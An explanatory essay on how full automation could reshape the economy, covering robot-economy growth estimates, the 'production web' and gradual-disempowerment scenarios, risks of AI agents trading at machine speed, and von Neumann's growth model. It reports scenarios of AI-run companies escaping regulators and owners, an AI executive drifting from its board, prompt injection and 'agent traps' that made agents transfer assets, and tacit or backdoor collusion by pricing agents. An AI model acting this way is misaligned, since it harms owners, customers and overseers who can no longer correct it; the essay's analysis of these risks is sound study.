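In these estimates, factories run day and night except for maintenance, and technology doesn't improve beyond what full automation requires. Better technology could make growth faster, but if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years, a bigger effect than Binder's shorter essay suggests.

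The first doubling would also take longer, because today's economy doesn't produce the mix of goods that would make it grow fastest. Machinery is 1.1% of US output, but would be about 17% in that mix. Binder thinks total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four.

Many economists expect far less from AI. Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, estimated that it would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade. Binder replies that such forecasts assume AI won't automate most work. The main disagreement is whether it will, and the tables can't show this because Binder's calculation assumes full automation.

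Other critics argue that mines and factories take too long to build. A mine that takes three years to open doesn't rule out yearly doubling, because a planner who will need eight times as much ore in three years can start all the mines now. But building that far ahead ties up machines that could have been making other machines. In Binder's model, an average delay of two years for buildings, with none for equipment, lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years.

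Binder considers a case where people still have to do one task in 20. He argues that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose other tasks had been automated could move to the remaining ones. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects machines to have learned those tasks too by then.

This is the same 5% as in the factory example, but with a large reserve of labour. That reserve helps only if the people who lose their jobs can do the jobs that remain. A truck driver might learn to install solar panels in a few months, but not to repair the machines that print circuits on chips. The tables also don't show this kind of shortage, because they combine thousands of products into each industry. A factory could be waiting for one special bearing while the total output of "machinery" looked ample.

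### Checking the machines' work

Some people expect the last human task to be checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which are hard to expand. They sort work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
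|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues expect more work to fall into the runaway risk zone as AI improves. A company that uses this work without checking it saves money immediately, while other people bear part of the cost of any mistakes. They warn that this could lead to a "hollow economy", where measured output is high but much of it isn't what people wanted.

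They also expect checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it, often in junior jobs, which AI may replace first. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the arrangement Catalini recommends as a sandwich, in which people set the goal, machines do the work, and people check it and take responsibility.

The argument is weaker for mass-produced goods. An inspector who tests 3,000 randomly chosen parts and finds no faults can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is faulty, whether the factory made a hundred thousand parts or a hundred million. So human checking doesn't have to grow with output. Sensors can also do much of the inspection, as Freitas and Zachary expected they would in their automatic factory. Some intellectual work is easy to check too, since a computer program can verify every step of a mathematical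 proof written in a suitable formal language.

Sampling works less well when each job is different or a rare mistake would be disastrous. Testing 3,000 parts will probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million. A bridge design is a single product, and an error in it may not show for years.

Catalini and colleagues think that using AI instead of people to check AI's work would create false confidence, because the checker may miss the same kinds of errors that the first AI makes. Suppose an AI gets 1% of jobs wrong. A checker that misses one mistake in ten would leave errors in 0.1% of jobs, but one that misses eight in ten because it was trained in the same way would leave errors in 0.8%. This is a reason to use different kinds of checkers, including people for the most dangerous errors, but it doesn't show that people must check everything.

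A shortage of people to check work also differs from a shortage of parts such as chips, because it doesn't force production to stop. If the law required an engineer to approve every bridge design, a firm whose engineers could properly check ten a week would be limited to ten. Without that rule, the firm could sell a thousand, and might discover which designs were unsafe only after selling them.

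## How could companies come to trade mainly with one another and not with people?

Companies could come to trade mainly with one another if machines replaced their workers, managers and investors, and if other automated companies became their best customers. Many companies already sell only to other companies. The miller in the bread economy never deals with a household, but the bakery sells to households, so people still eat what the miller helps to make. In the "ascended economy" and the "production web", the chain of sales no longer ends with people.

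### The battery company

Scott Alexander sets out his version in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a blog post for which he loosely credits the philosopher Nick Land. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Everyone connected with it wants something other than batteries, and he replaces them one by one:

| Role | What the person wants | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | To improve people's lives | A program that searches for better designs |
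| Workers | To support their families | Robots |
| Chief executive | A large yacht | A program that runs the business |
| Shareholders | A comfortable retirement | An investment fund that a program controls |
| Customer | A car to take her child to football practice | Companies whose trucks carry raw materials |

Alexander then imagines the same change everywhere. Automated banks lend to automated companies, which dig mines, build factories and sell robots to one another. The economy grows quickly, but he calls it "utterly pointless".

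Profit explains some of these steps better than others. Companies have replaced workers with machines for centuries, and some are starting to replace managers. Andon Labs, which began with an AI-run vending machine, now has AI agents running shops and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the agents hire staff, manage supplies and pass labour inspections without a human decision-maker. This is the company's own account, and the shops and cafés still employ people and sell to them.

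The owners are harder to replace. Alexander pointed to the DAO, an investment fund that had no manager and allocated its money by members' votes. He thought someone might combine such a fund with a program that was good at choosing investments. But people would still have put in the money, and they would expect it back.

The company makes more money without its workers and chief executive, but he gives no business reason for the last step, in which he asks the reader to imagine that the mother who bought the car has gone.

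### Steel and mining robots

Alexander also describes how companies might stop needing human customers. In this example, one company buys only steel and makes only mining robots, while another does the reverse. Each accepts either money or the other's product. If a robot produces more steel over its life than it takes to build another, the two companies can keep trading and growing without selling anything to anyone else. A real version would also need electricity, chips and bearings, so it would have to include many more companies.

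Alexander himself doubts that such loops would form. He argues that the first companies had to sell to people, and that even if later companies sold only to other companies, each would still exist because of something people wanted. Nobody wants an endless supply of steel and mining robots, so nobody would pay to start such a loop, and it could form only by accident. He thinks ownership also traces back to people, because they invested in the first companies, even if those companies then invested in others.

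His example of an accidental loop is a pair of pricing programs that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million, but that loop only changed a price and didn't produce anything.

Alexander sees one way around his objection. There might be a hundred layers of suppliers between people and a company that produces raw materials. If each layer departs slightly from what its customers want, the hundredth could end up far from what people want. For illustration, if 98% of each layer's work served its customers, only about 13% of the hundredth layer's work would serve people. He mentions, as a possible example, a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from the time signals take to cross the Atlantic.

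This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the departures. But a bakery that gets flour it doesn't want can switch to another miller, and everything the bakery and its suppliers earn has to come from what people pay for bread. Small departures would add up only if these pressures didn't correct them, perhaps because every miller had the same fault or the program buying the flour couldn't detect it.

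A loop might also start with a machine that had its own money to spend. Alexander imagines a charity with a permanent instruction to fund mathematics, and notes that its influence would depend on its share of all the money. A self-replicating economic agent that kept its earnings would be a similar buyer, since it would keep paying for computing whether or not any person benefited. Judging by how little the iLands agents have to spend, such agents would have very little influence at present.

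### The production web

Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and companies share power, so no single one causes the disaster. The main version goes like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
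2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so most of them adopt it.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another, because they can agree deals faster. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a production web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. These companies replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages.
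5. People can buy plenty of cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies, so regulators can't follow what they are doing, and it is hard to prove harm in court while prices are so low.
6. People realise too late that the companies aren't working for their benefit. By then they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people die out.

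Critch then gives two variations that change some details but end the same way as the original. In the first, software replaces engineers before managers. In the second, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports from both. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs too, or lose influence.

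He also describes a much faster version, in which automated organisations build factories that make more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day until it runs out of resources.

People's purchasing power rises for most of the story, because goods are cheap and former workers have good pensions. It collapses only near the end, when the companies stop providing what people need, so household incomes and prices would give little warning.

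### Why changing one company might not help

Critch calls this kind of competition a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when something disrupts part of it, and agent-agnostic because it leads to the same result no matter who takes each step.

His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. If you wanted to keep one person away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

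Competition could push companies to automate fully. Suppose twenty mining companies sell the same ore, and only one keeps its human managers, which makes its ore 5% more expensive. Buyers switch to the other nineteen. The company then has to automate or close, and either way the industry ends up fully automated. Making one company's AI system safer would fail for the same reason if it slowed the company down or raised its prices.

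Critch therefore suggests that developers give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and that companies and governments find ways to compete less and cooperate more. He thinks both remedies may be necessary.

Critch chose the ending of every version of the story, so the versions illustrate a robust process but aren't evidence that competition is one. In the mining example, a government could require all twenty companies to keep human managers, just as governments set minimum wages and safety standards for whole industries. Critch answers that companies would move to countries with looser rules. This argument applies to some industries more than others. Software companies can move fairly easily, but a copper mine can't, and a new factory takes time to build.

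### Why would anyone automate the customer?

*The Autofac Era*, a blog post about a mostly automated economy, argues that people would remain the buyers because a company can save money by replacing a worker with a machine but gains nothing by replacing a customer. As long as AI systems have no goals of their own, the post argues, they have no reason to produce anything that people don't want. It also argues that any part of an economy that serves only itself is a bubble and will collapse.

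An early reader of *Ascended Economy?* similarly argued that even if AI made almost everyone's work obsolete, a few million extremely rich people would still want things.

Some readers of *The Autofac Era* disagreed. One expected rich and powerful people to join forces with AI systems and compete for control, which would create plenty of demand for weapons and machines without any spending by ordinary households. Another pointed out that people who make profits want to use them for something. If the rich kept all the income, companies would still have customers, but they would make more palaces and private planes and fewer ordinary cars and houses.

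An economy could also lose its human customers without anyone deciding to replace them. An investment fund with a rule to reinvest all its profits will buy machines but no consumer goods such as food. Its owners may have chosen the rule to be richer later, but they benefit only if they can still change it and eventually do so.

### Would the companies serve their shareholders?

Several commenters on Critch's post raised the question of ownership. If a company's AI system were aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it did what they wanted, the company would still automate and trade with other automated companies, but it would pay out its profits or spend them as the shareholders wished. The commenters asked why such a company would try to maximise production, and how its shareholders would lose out. One added that paying the shareholders would barely slow the company's growth.

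Critch replied that boards of directors would give up control a little at a time. At first, the automated chief executive would often check its decisions with the board. But this would take time, and rivals that checked less would move faster, so the board would tell it to check less too. Every board might want them all to slow down, but they would fail to agree on how.

One commenter answered that an AI chief executive that keeps the board happy while drifting from what the board wants is simply misaligned, and that alignment research already aims to prevent this. Another thought that a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down, as long as the governments' own AI advisers warned them honestly about the danger.

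Critch is probably right that boards would stop approving individual deals. But a board could let a program make a million deals a day and still decide once a year what to do with the profits. That decision would take little time, so competition gives the board much less reason to hand it over to a program. The production web ends badly only if boards also lose control of that decision.

### States that don't need taxpayers

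In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. Gradual disempowerment is their term for people losing influence over all three as AI takes over more of the work, even if no AI system is trying to seize power. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because institutions need people's work.

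"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, or even get richer, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

A government needs its citizens for several things, including tax revenue. If it gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a policy that cuts everyone's wages by a tenth costs it about 8% of its revenue. If wage taxes provide only 5%, and taxes on AI companies provide most of the rest, the same policy costs it 0.5%. The government then has much less reason to care whether people are healthy, educated and able to work.

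Governments also need people to serve as officials, police officers and soldiers. These people may refuse orders or withdraw their support if the government treats the public badly. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken this check by replacing many of these workers and by detecting protests before they grow.

Their main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Both have shared a good deal of their oil income with citizens while giving them little political power, so they are better examples of relative than absolute disempowerment.

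A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. People might keep their purchasing power for years, but they would have less leverage if the government decided to cut the payments.

### Replies to the argument

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses corporations run by AI, argues that people would still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct payments to those who lost their jobs. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that automated companies must leave people powerless, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect elections to continue but to have less effect on what governments do.

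In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose work or influence might organise, strike or change the government, and even the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict well before it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. Jedlička is right that it could also succeed, though he doesn't show how likely that is.

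In the most far-reaching reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson agrees that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the companies. If AI systems earn wages, competition between copies may push their pay down to their running costs, as with the 200 copies in the earlier example. Governments could also tax those wages. Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to become extremely powerful, unless the AI systems are misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

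Kulveit answered that property is only as secure as the state that protects it, and that owners can keep a title after losing the power that went with it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another reader replied that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of owners losing control without noticing, although it shows that they can lose it.

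### Do the owners keep control?

The argument depends most on the premise that owners lose control of what their companies do with the profits. If owners kept control, every company could be fully automated and sell mainly to other companies, and the system would still serve its owners. They might choose to reinvest nearly everything for many years, but they could later spend more on themselves or give some of it away.

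Owners could lose control because their AI systems were misaligned, because they stopped checking what the systems did, or because governments stopped enforcing owners' rights. Davidson describes one way this might happen without any AI system trying to seize power. To keep up with competitors, people might have to use systems that gave them less than 1% of the value the systems created and used the rest for other purposes. He considers this scenario coherent but isn't convinced it would happen.

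People often delegate day-to-day decisions and later take them back, so delegation alone isn't a permanent loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. No such loss has happened so far. The shops and cafés that Andon Labs runs are evidence that owners will let AI agents make everyday decisions, but not that owners have lost the power to close the shops or take the profits.

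Most people could lose purchasing power even if this premise were false, as would happen on the imaginary island if one family owned all the robots. People who had no shares and could no longer sell their work would depend on the owners' generosity or on a government that could tax the owners.

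## What can go wrong when agents trade with agents at machine speed?

When AI agents trade with one another faster than people can follow, one price change can set off another until prices soar or crash. Many agents can also make the same mistake at once, sellers can end up charging more without agreeing to, and one missed payment can cause others. This instability is a separate risk from lost wages, because it can happen even if agents take no one's job. A nurse could keep her job and her pay, but a crash could still cut the value of her pension fund, or a fault in ordering software could leave her local shops short of food. Instability could also come sooner than lost wages, because agents can cause it without being able to run a mine or a factory.

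### How a shock gets out

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, sort markets of AI agents by origin and permeability. Origin is whether people design the market or it grows by itself as companies adopt agents. Permeability is how easily events inside the market affect the human economy, and the other way round.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran their self-copying servers on a private bitcoin network that was designed and almost sealed, so nobody outside it lost anything when the servers ran out of money. The iLands platform is more open, since its agents email strangers and earn real dollars. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect that without a change of course, a vast, unplanned agent economy will emerge, probably with few barriers between it and the ordinary economy. In the extreme case, agents would take part in the ordinary economy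 directly.

Suppose agents trade in a token of their own, and its price falls to zero. If only agents hold the token, the losses stay among them. But if a bank has lent $60 million against $100 million of these tokens, it could lose the whole $60 million, and might then lend less to bakeries that have never dealt with an agent.

A separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for dollars, could partly insulate the wider economy from failures in the agent market. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because people want agents to do things like book real hotels. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single company or government controls how open the market is to the rest of the economy. A company that connects its agents to customers' bank accounts gains business, while most of the added risk falls on others.

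### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In 2011 two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The cheaper of the two was priced at $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how he worked out why the prices kept rising by checking the page every day. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so they doubled roughly every three days.

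The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. If the same rules had continued, the higher price would have returned to its peak in about 51 days.

Each rule made some sense by itself. One seller wanted to slightly undercut its rival. Eisen guesses that the other didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more. Whether prices rose or fell depended on the product of the two multipliers, and each seller had chosen only one of them. If bordeebook's multiplier had been 1.001, the product would have been just under 1 and prices would have fallen slowly.

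A maximum price in either program would have stopped the loop. People could also see that the price was absurd and refuse to pay. But a lending program that valued a bookseller's stock at list prices might have made a loan based on that price.

### A thousand copies of one model

Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents' mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose 1,000 trading agents each have a 1% chance of misreading the day's news and selling everything. If their mistakes are independent, about ten sell on a typical day and almost never more than 30, too few to crash the market. If they all run the same model and misread the same news, the average is still ten a day, but none of them sells on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day they all sell and the market crashes.

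Using more models helps less than one might hope. With three unrelated models and equal shares of the market, a third of the agents would sell together on about 3% of days. Real models are also not unrelated. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a review from the academic consortium IC3 of what AI and digital assets can do for each other, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note that prompts that trick one model into breaking its rules often work on others. They suggest designing agent economies for diversity to protect against failures that spread.

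Shared weaknesses also give attackers more to gain. Tomašev and colleagues describe "agent traps", websites or other content built to make visiting agents spend money or reveal secrets. A trap that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on thousands. Allen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tampered with the context used by agents on ElizaOS, an AI investment platform, and got them to transfer assets.

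Agents can distort prices without causing a crash if their mistakes are all biased in the same direction. When shopping agents occasionally choose the wrong brand at random, the errors mostly cancel out, but Hadfield and Koh explain that if the agents all favour one marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want.

### Collusion without an agreement

Two petrol stations each sell 500 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, so each makes $50. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it makes $90 that day. The other matches the cut the next morning, and from then on each makes $45. The first station gains $40 once and then loses $5 a day, so it is worse off after eight days of matched prices.

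If the rival's software matches the cut within a minute, the gain shrinks to about three cents. Neither station then has any reason to lower its price, even if the managers have never spoken. Economists call this tacit collusion. Unlike in a crash, prices stay stable and high, so people can buy less with the same wages.

Hadfield and Koh report that both independent pricing algorithms and agents built on language models have kept prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games. They also cite evidence from Germany, where pricing software spread among petrol stations from 2017. In places with two competing stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software.

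One explanation is that the algorithms don't experiment enough to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. In one study, making them experiment more pushed prices back down. Another explanation, from simulated financial markets, is that an algorithm that trades aggressively and happens to lose money may never try it again. Once every algorithm has had this experience, they all trade cautiously and profit at other investors' expense. Allen and colleagues stress that the algorithms in this study had no direct way to communicate.

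Hadfield and Koh describe a possibility they call "backdoor collusion", in which a company that sells pricing agents to several competitors could make its product more attractive by building agents that keep prices high when they meet one another. Agents can also push prices down, because a shopping agent can compare a hundred sellers with almost no effort. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether buyers or sellers have the better agents.

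### Orders and debts that fail together

Agents that buy from one another will also owe one another money. In a line of agents, each might owe the next $100, expect $100 from the one before, and keep $10 in reserve. If the first agent fails and pays nothing, the second can pay only its $10, the third can pay $20, and so on. The nine agents after the first would all pay less than they owe, and the next could pay in full. With reserves of $5, nineteen would fall short.

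If both businesses were run by people, the one that couldn't pay on time would probably phone and ask for another week. Agents that cancel an order or call in a loan as soon as a payment is late leave no time for that call, unless their owners have told them to wait.

Self-replicating agents may have especially small reserves because they spend money on copies that they could otherwise save. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation, steady income favoured the less cautious servers, so a long period of steady income could fill the market with agents that wouldn't survive a long interruption in it.

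The best-known failure at machine speed is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse, according to Hadfield and Koh. Market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy when others sell, had largely become automated. The programs could take on less risk than traditional firms, so they couldn't absorb a large wave of selling. Few people outside finance felt the crash because most of the loss reversed the same afternoon.

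Those programs were far simpler than today's agents. Economists usually study such cascades by first specifying exactly how each participant learns and decides. Hadfield and Koh raise two questions that don't have good answers yet: how anyone could do this for agents whose behaviour even their developers can't fully predict, and which interventions would still work if the predictions were wrong.

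### Experiments with language-model agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which some agents represent restaurants and others customers. The experimenters varied the level of competition and had some restaurants cheat with psychological pressure, fake credentials or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. They also tested whether the order of search results or offers affected what agents chose.

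The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave replying quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering a better product. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when search worked perfectly, but results got much worse as the market grew. If real agents have the same bias, sellers will compete to answer faster, and the market will speed up even though no customer wants it to.

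Haggling might speed up in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants constantly bargain with each other. They cite early experiments in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users. People with cheaper, less capable assistants could lose a little on every purchase.

Language models can also cooperate in some situations and fail to coordinate in others. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which models cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. Two sellers who cooperate in this way when setting prices are colluding. The models did badly at the "battle of the sexes", a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

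These experiments measure how well agents choose and bargain, which is weak evidence about whether a large market of them would crash. The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts on simulations that address that question more directly. According to Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the simulations are meant to find the conditions under which AI trading agents would herd, and whether giving the agents different objectives would prevent it.

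### What financial authorities said in 2026

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that letter to a parliamentary committee on 1 April. She said that financial firms had not yet adopted agents or other advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps quickly. A year earlier, the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* had warned that AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and react in the same way under stress.

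On 10 June the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, said that more autonomous AI could amplify risks to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). It proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms, on matters such as cyber risk and reliance on outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB has since finalised them.

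On 30 June, Breeden of the Bank of England told a European Central Bank conference that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, calls this a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a passage about stopping trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

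Trading agents are only one of the authorities' worries about AI. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) lists threats from the Bank's July report, including a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks and the increasingly opaque debts of AI companies. Any of these could cause a crisis without trading agents.

### Do existing safeguards already contain this?

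Markets have had fast algorithms for decades, and the existing protections against them have had mixed results. One such protection is the circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too far. In the 2010 crash, stock-index futures stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause. But on 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, which made it harder to work out what funds holding the halted shares were worth.

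A trading pause works by giving traders time to reconsider. If the agents all run the same model and nobody changes their instructions, they may start selling again when trading resumes. A pause also doesn't stop collusion, which causes no sudden price movement to detect.

Margin rules, which limit how much traders can borrow, strengthen reserves but can also force sales. For example, an agent might have $100 of shares and $80 of debt, under a rule that its own money must make up at least 20% of its holdings. If prices fall by 5%, it has $95 of shares and only $15 of its own money, so it must sell $20 of shares, about a fifth of its holdings, to comply. That sale pushes prices down further. Under a 40% rule, the same fall would force an agent that started with $100 of shares and $60 of debt to sell only $7.50 of shares. Strict margins therefore do a good deal to reduce the risk that forced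 sales will turn a small fall into a large one.

Both protections work only if an exchange, broker or lender can enforce them. Agents that trade through ordinary websites or private contracts may have nobody supervising them, and blockchain payments are usually impossible to reverse. Allen and colleagues propose building limits into the blockchain services themselves, such as spending caps and circuit breakers that suspend an agent when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. They say that how to enforce such limits is still an open research question. They also worry about agents that nobody can shut down.

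Tomašev and colleagues want supervision to run at machine speed too. AI overseers would watch for trouble, a second automated layer would temporarily freeze suspicious accounts or payments, and human experts would handle the hardest cases. But an overseer built on the same model as the agents might miss the same problems they do. Freezing an account can also spread a failure, because the next agent in the payment chain doesn't get paid.

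For now, the sceptic is probably right about regulated exchanges, where the protections exist and few firms have handed important decisions to agents. Other markets have weaker protections, but agents also trade less there than promoters suggest. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* describes a separate survey of more than 1,900 crypto projects, which found no clear evidence that most AI-agent platforms make trades autonomously, even though their tokens were together worth over $3 billion. Buyers of those tokens could still lose money in a crash, and token holders had already lost $191.7 million.

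## Can an economy keep growing if people buy nothing?

An economy could keep growing without human customers if machines used its output to make more machines. Businesses would sell everything they made to one another and use the revenue to pay for what they bought. Economists have had a mathematical model of this kind of growth since the 1930s. But the model assumes unlimited land and energy, and it doesn't explain why anyone would keep investing without ever consuming.

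### The objection that robots don't shop

A common objection is that full automation would defeat itself, because people without wages can't buy what the robots make. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) predicts that wages would fall to zero, causing a self-reinforcing collapse in demand unless people had another source of income. O'Reilly's *AI and the Next Economy* also argues that demand "requires broadly distributed purchasing power".

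A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's estimate of how fast a robot economy could double, asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Another reader replied by imagining a planet where someone keeps building automated factories, which can double in number every month whether or not the local creatures want anything they make.

If people can't afford goods like bread and family cars, the companies that make them lose sales, and the economy may fall into recession before other spending replaces what households used to spend. But companies also buy from each other. In Scott Alexander's example, a steel company and a mining-robot company could keep growing by selling only to each other.

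### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy can grow. He presented the model at Princeton in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). Producers in this economy make goods mainly from one another, so coal might go into steel and steel into mining coal. Each process turns a fixed list of inputs into a fixed list of outputs over one period. Von Neumann made three important assumptions:

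- Doubling all the inputs doubles the output.
- Natural resources and labour can expand without limit.
- Workers consume only necessities, and all other income goes back into production.

Workers' food is therefore an input in this model, like coal for a furnace. Replacing the workers with robots changes the inputs from food and clothes to electricity and spare parts, but the mathematics stays the same.

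Suppose process i uses a_ij units of good j and makes b_ij units of it, and x_i is the scale at which the process runs. The whole economy can grow by a factor of α per period if, for every good j,

α × Σ a_ij x_i ≤ Σ b_ij x_i

where Σ means adding up over all the processes. In words, the economy must make at least α times as much of every good as it uses. The good in shortest supply sets the limit, however plentiful the others are.

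Von Neumann proved that some set of prices and production levels keeps such an economy in balance, and that the available technology alone determines α. In this balance, any good in surplus is free, nobody runs a process that loses money, and the interest rate equals the growth rate. The factor α can be less than 1, in which case the economy uses up more than it makes and shrinks.

### Steel and robots

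An economy with only two goods shows how this works. Robots wear out completely in one period, and production needs these inputs:

| To make | Steel | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| One tonne of steel | 0.1 tonnes | 0.3 |
| One robot | 0.5 tonnes | 0.2 |

Suppose the economy starts with 1,000 tonnes of steel and 881 robots. In the first period, steelmakers use 185 tonnes and 555 robots to make 1,850 tonnes of steel. Robot makers use the other 815 tonnes and 326 robots to make 1,630 robots. The economy now has about 1.85 times as much of both goods and can repeat the process. After ten periods it is about 470 times its original size, even though people have bought nothing.

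The factor of 1.85 comes from the share of output, λ, that the economy needs just to replace what it uses. The table implies that

(λ − 0.1) × (λ − 0.2) = 0.5 × 0.3

so λ is about 0.54, and the growth factor is 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85.

Each industry's sales also cover the cost of its expansion. If steel sells for $1,000 a tonne and a robot for $1,468, a tonne of steel costs about $540 to make and a robot about $794. Both products sell for 1.85 times what they cost to make. The steelmakers earn $1.85 million from their 1,850 tonnes, which is what they need to buy the steel and robots to produce 85% more in the next period. The same is true of the robot makers.

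An economy that starts with the wrong mix has to correct it first. With 1,000 tonnes of steel and only 100 robots, for example, much of the steel would go unused until there were more robots. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the "turnpike theorems", which show that the best long-term plan is to move to the fastest-growing mix and stay close to it most of the time, as a driver on a long trip detours to reach a motorway.

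The economy also has to be productive enough. If both goods needed twice as much of each input, the growth factor would be 0.93, so the economy would shrink by 7% a period. More customers wouldn't help, since anything they consumed would make the economy shrink faster.

Binder used von Neumann's method to estimate how fast a US robot economy could double. He also applied it to 18 mostly rich countries, using less detailed data and assuming labour is free. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an average doubling time of 1.3 years, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts. The estimates range from about one year in France to 1.8 in Germany, so the possibility of fast growth doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry.

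### When people take a share

If people take 20% of the steel and robots each period for houses and household help, the other 80% goes back into production, and the growth factor falls to 0.8 × 1.85, or 1.48. If they take about 46%, the rest only replaces what production used up, and growth stops.

In this model, consumption slows growth, because a robot that cleans someone's kitchen isn't making steel. In a recession, by contrast, more spending helps the economy grow by putting idle factories back to work. Von Neumann's economy has no idle factories, so it can't show whether a real economy would get through the change from human customers to machine ones.

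In 1960 Michio Morishima added wages and owners' consumption to the model, as HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains. In the steel and robot economy, the growth rate is the profit rate multiplied by the share of profit that owners reinvest. The profit rate is 85%, so if owners reinvest 56.5% of their profits, the economy grows by 48%, the same rate as when people take 20% of output.

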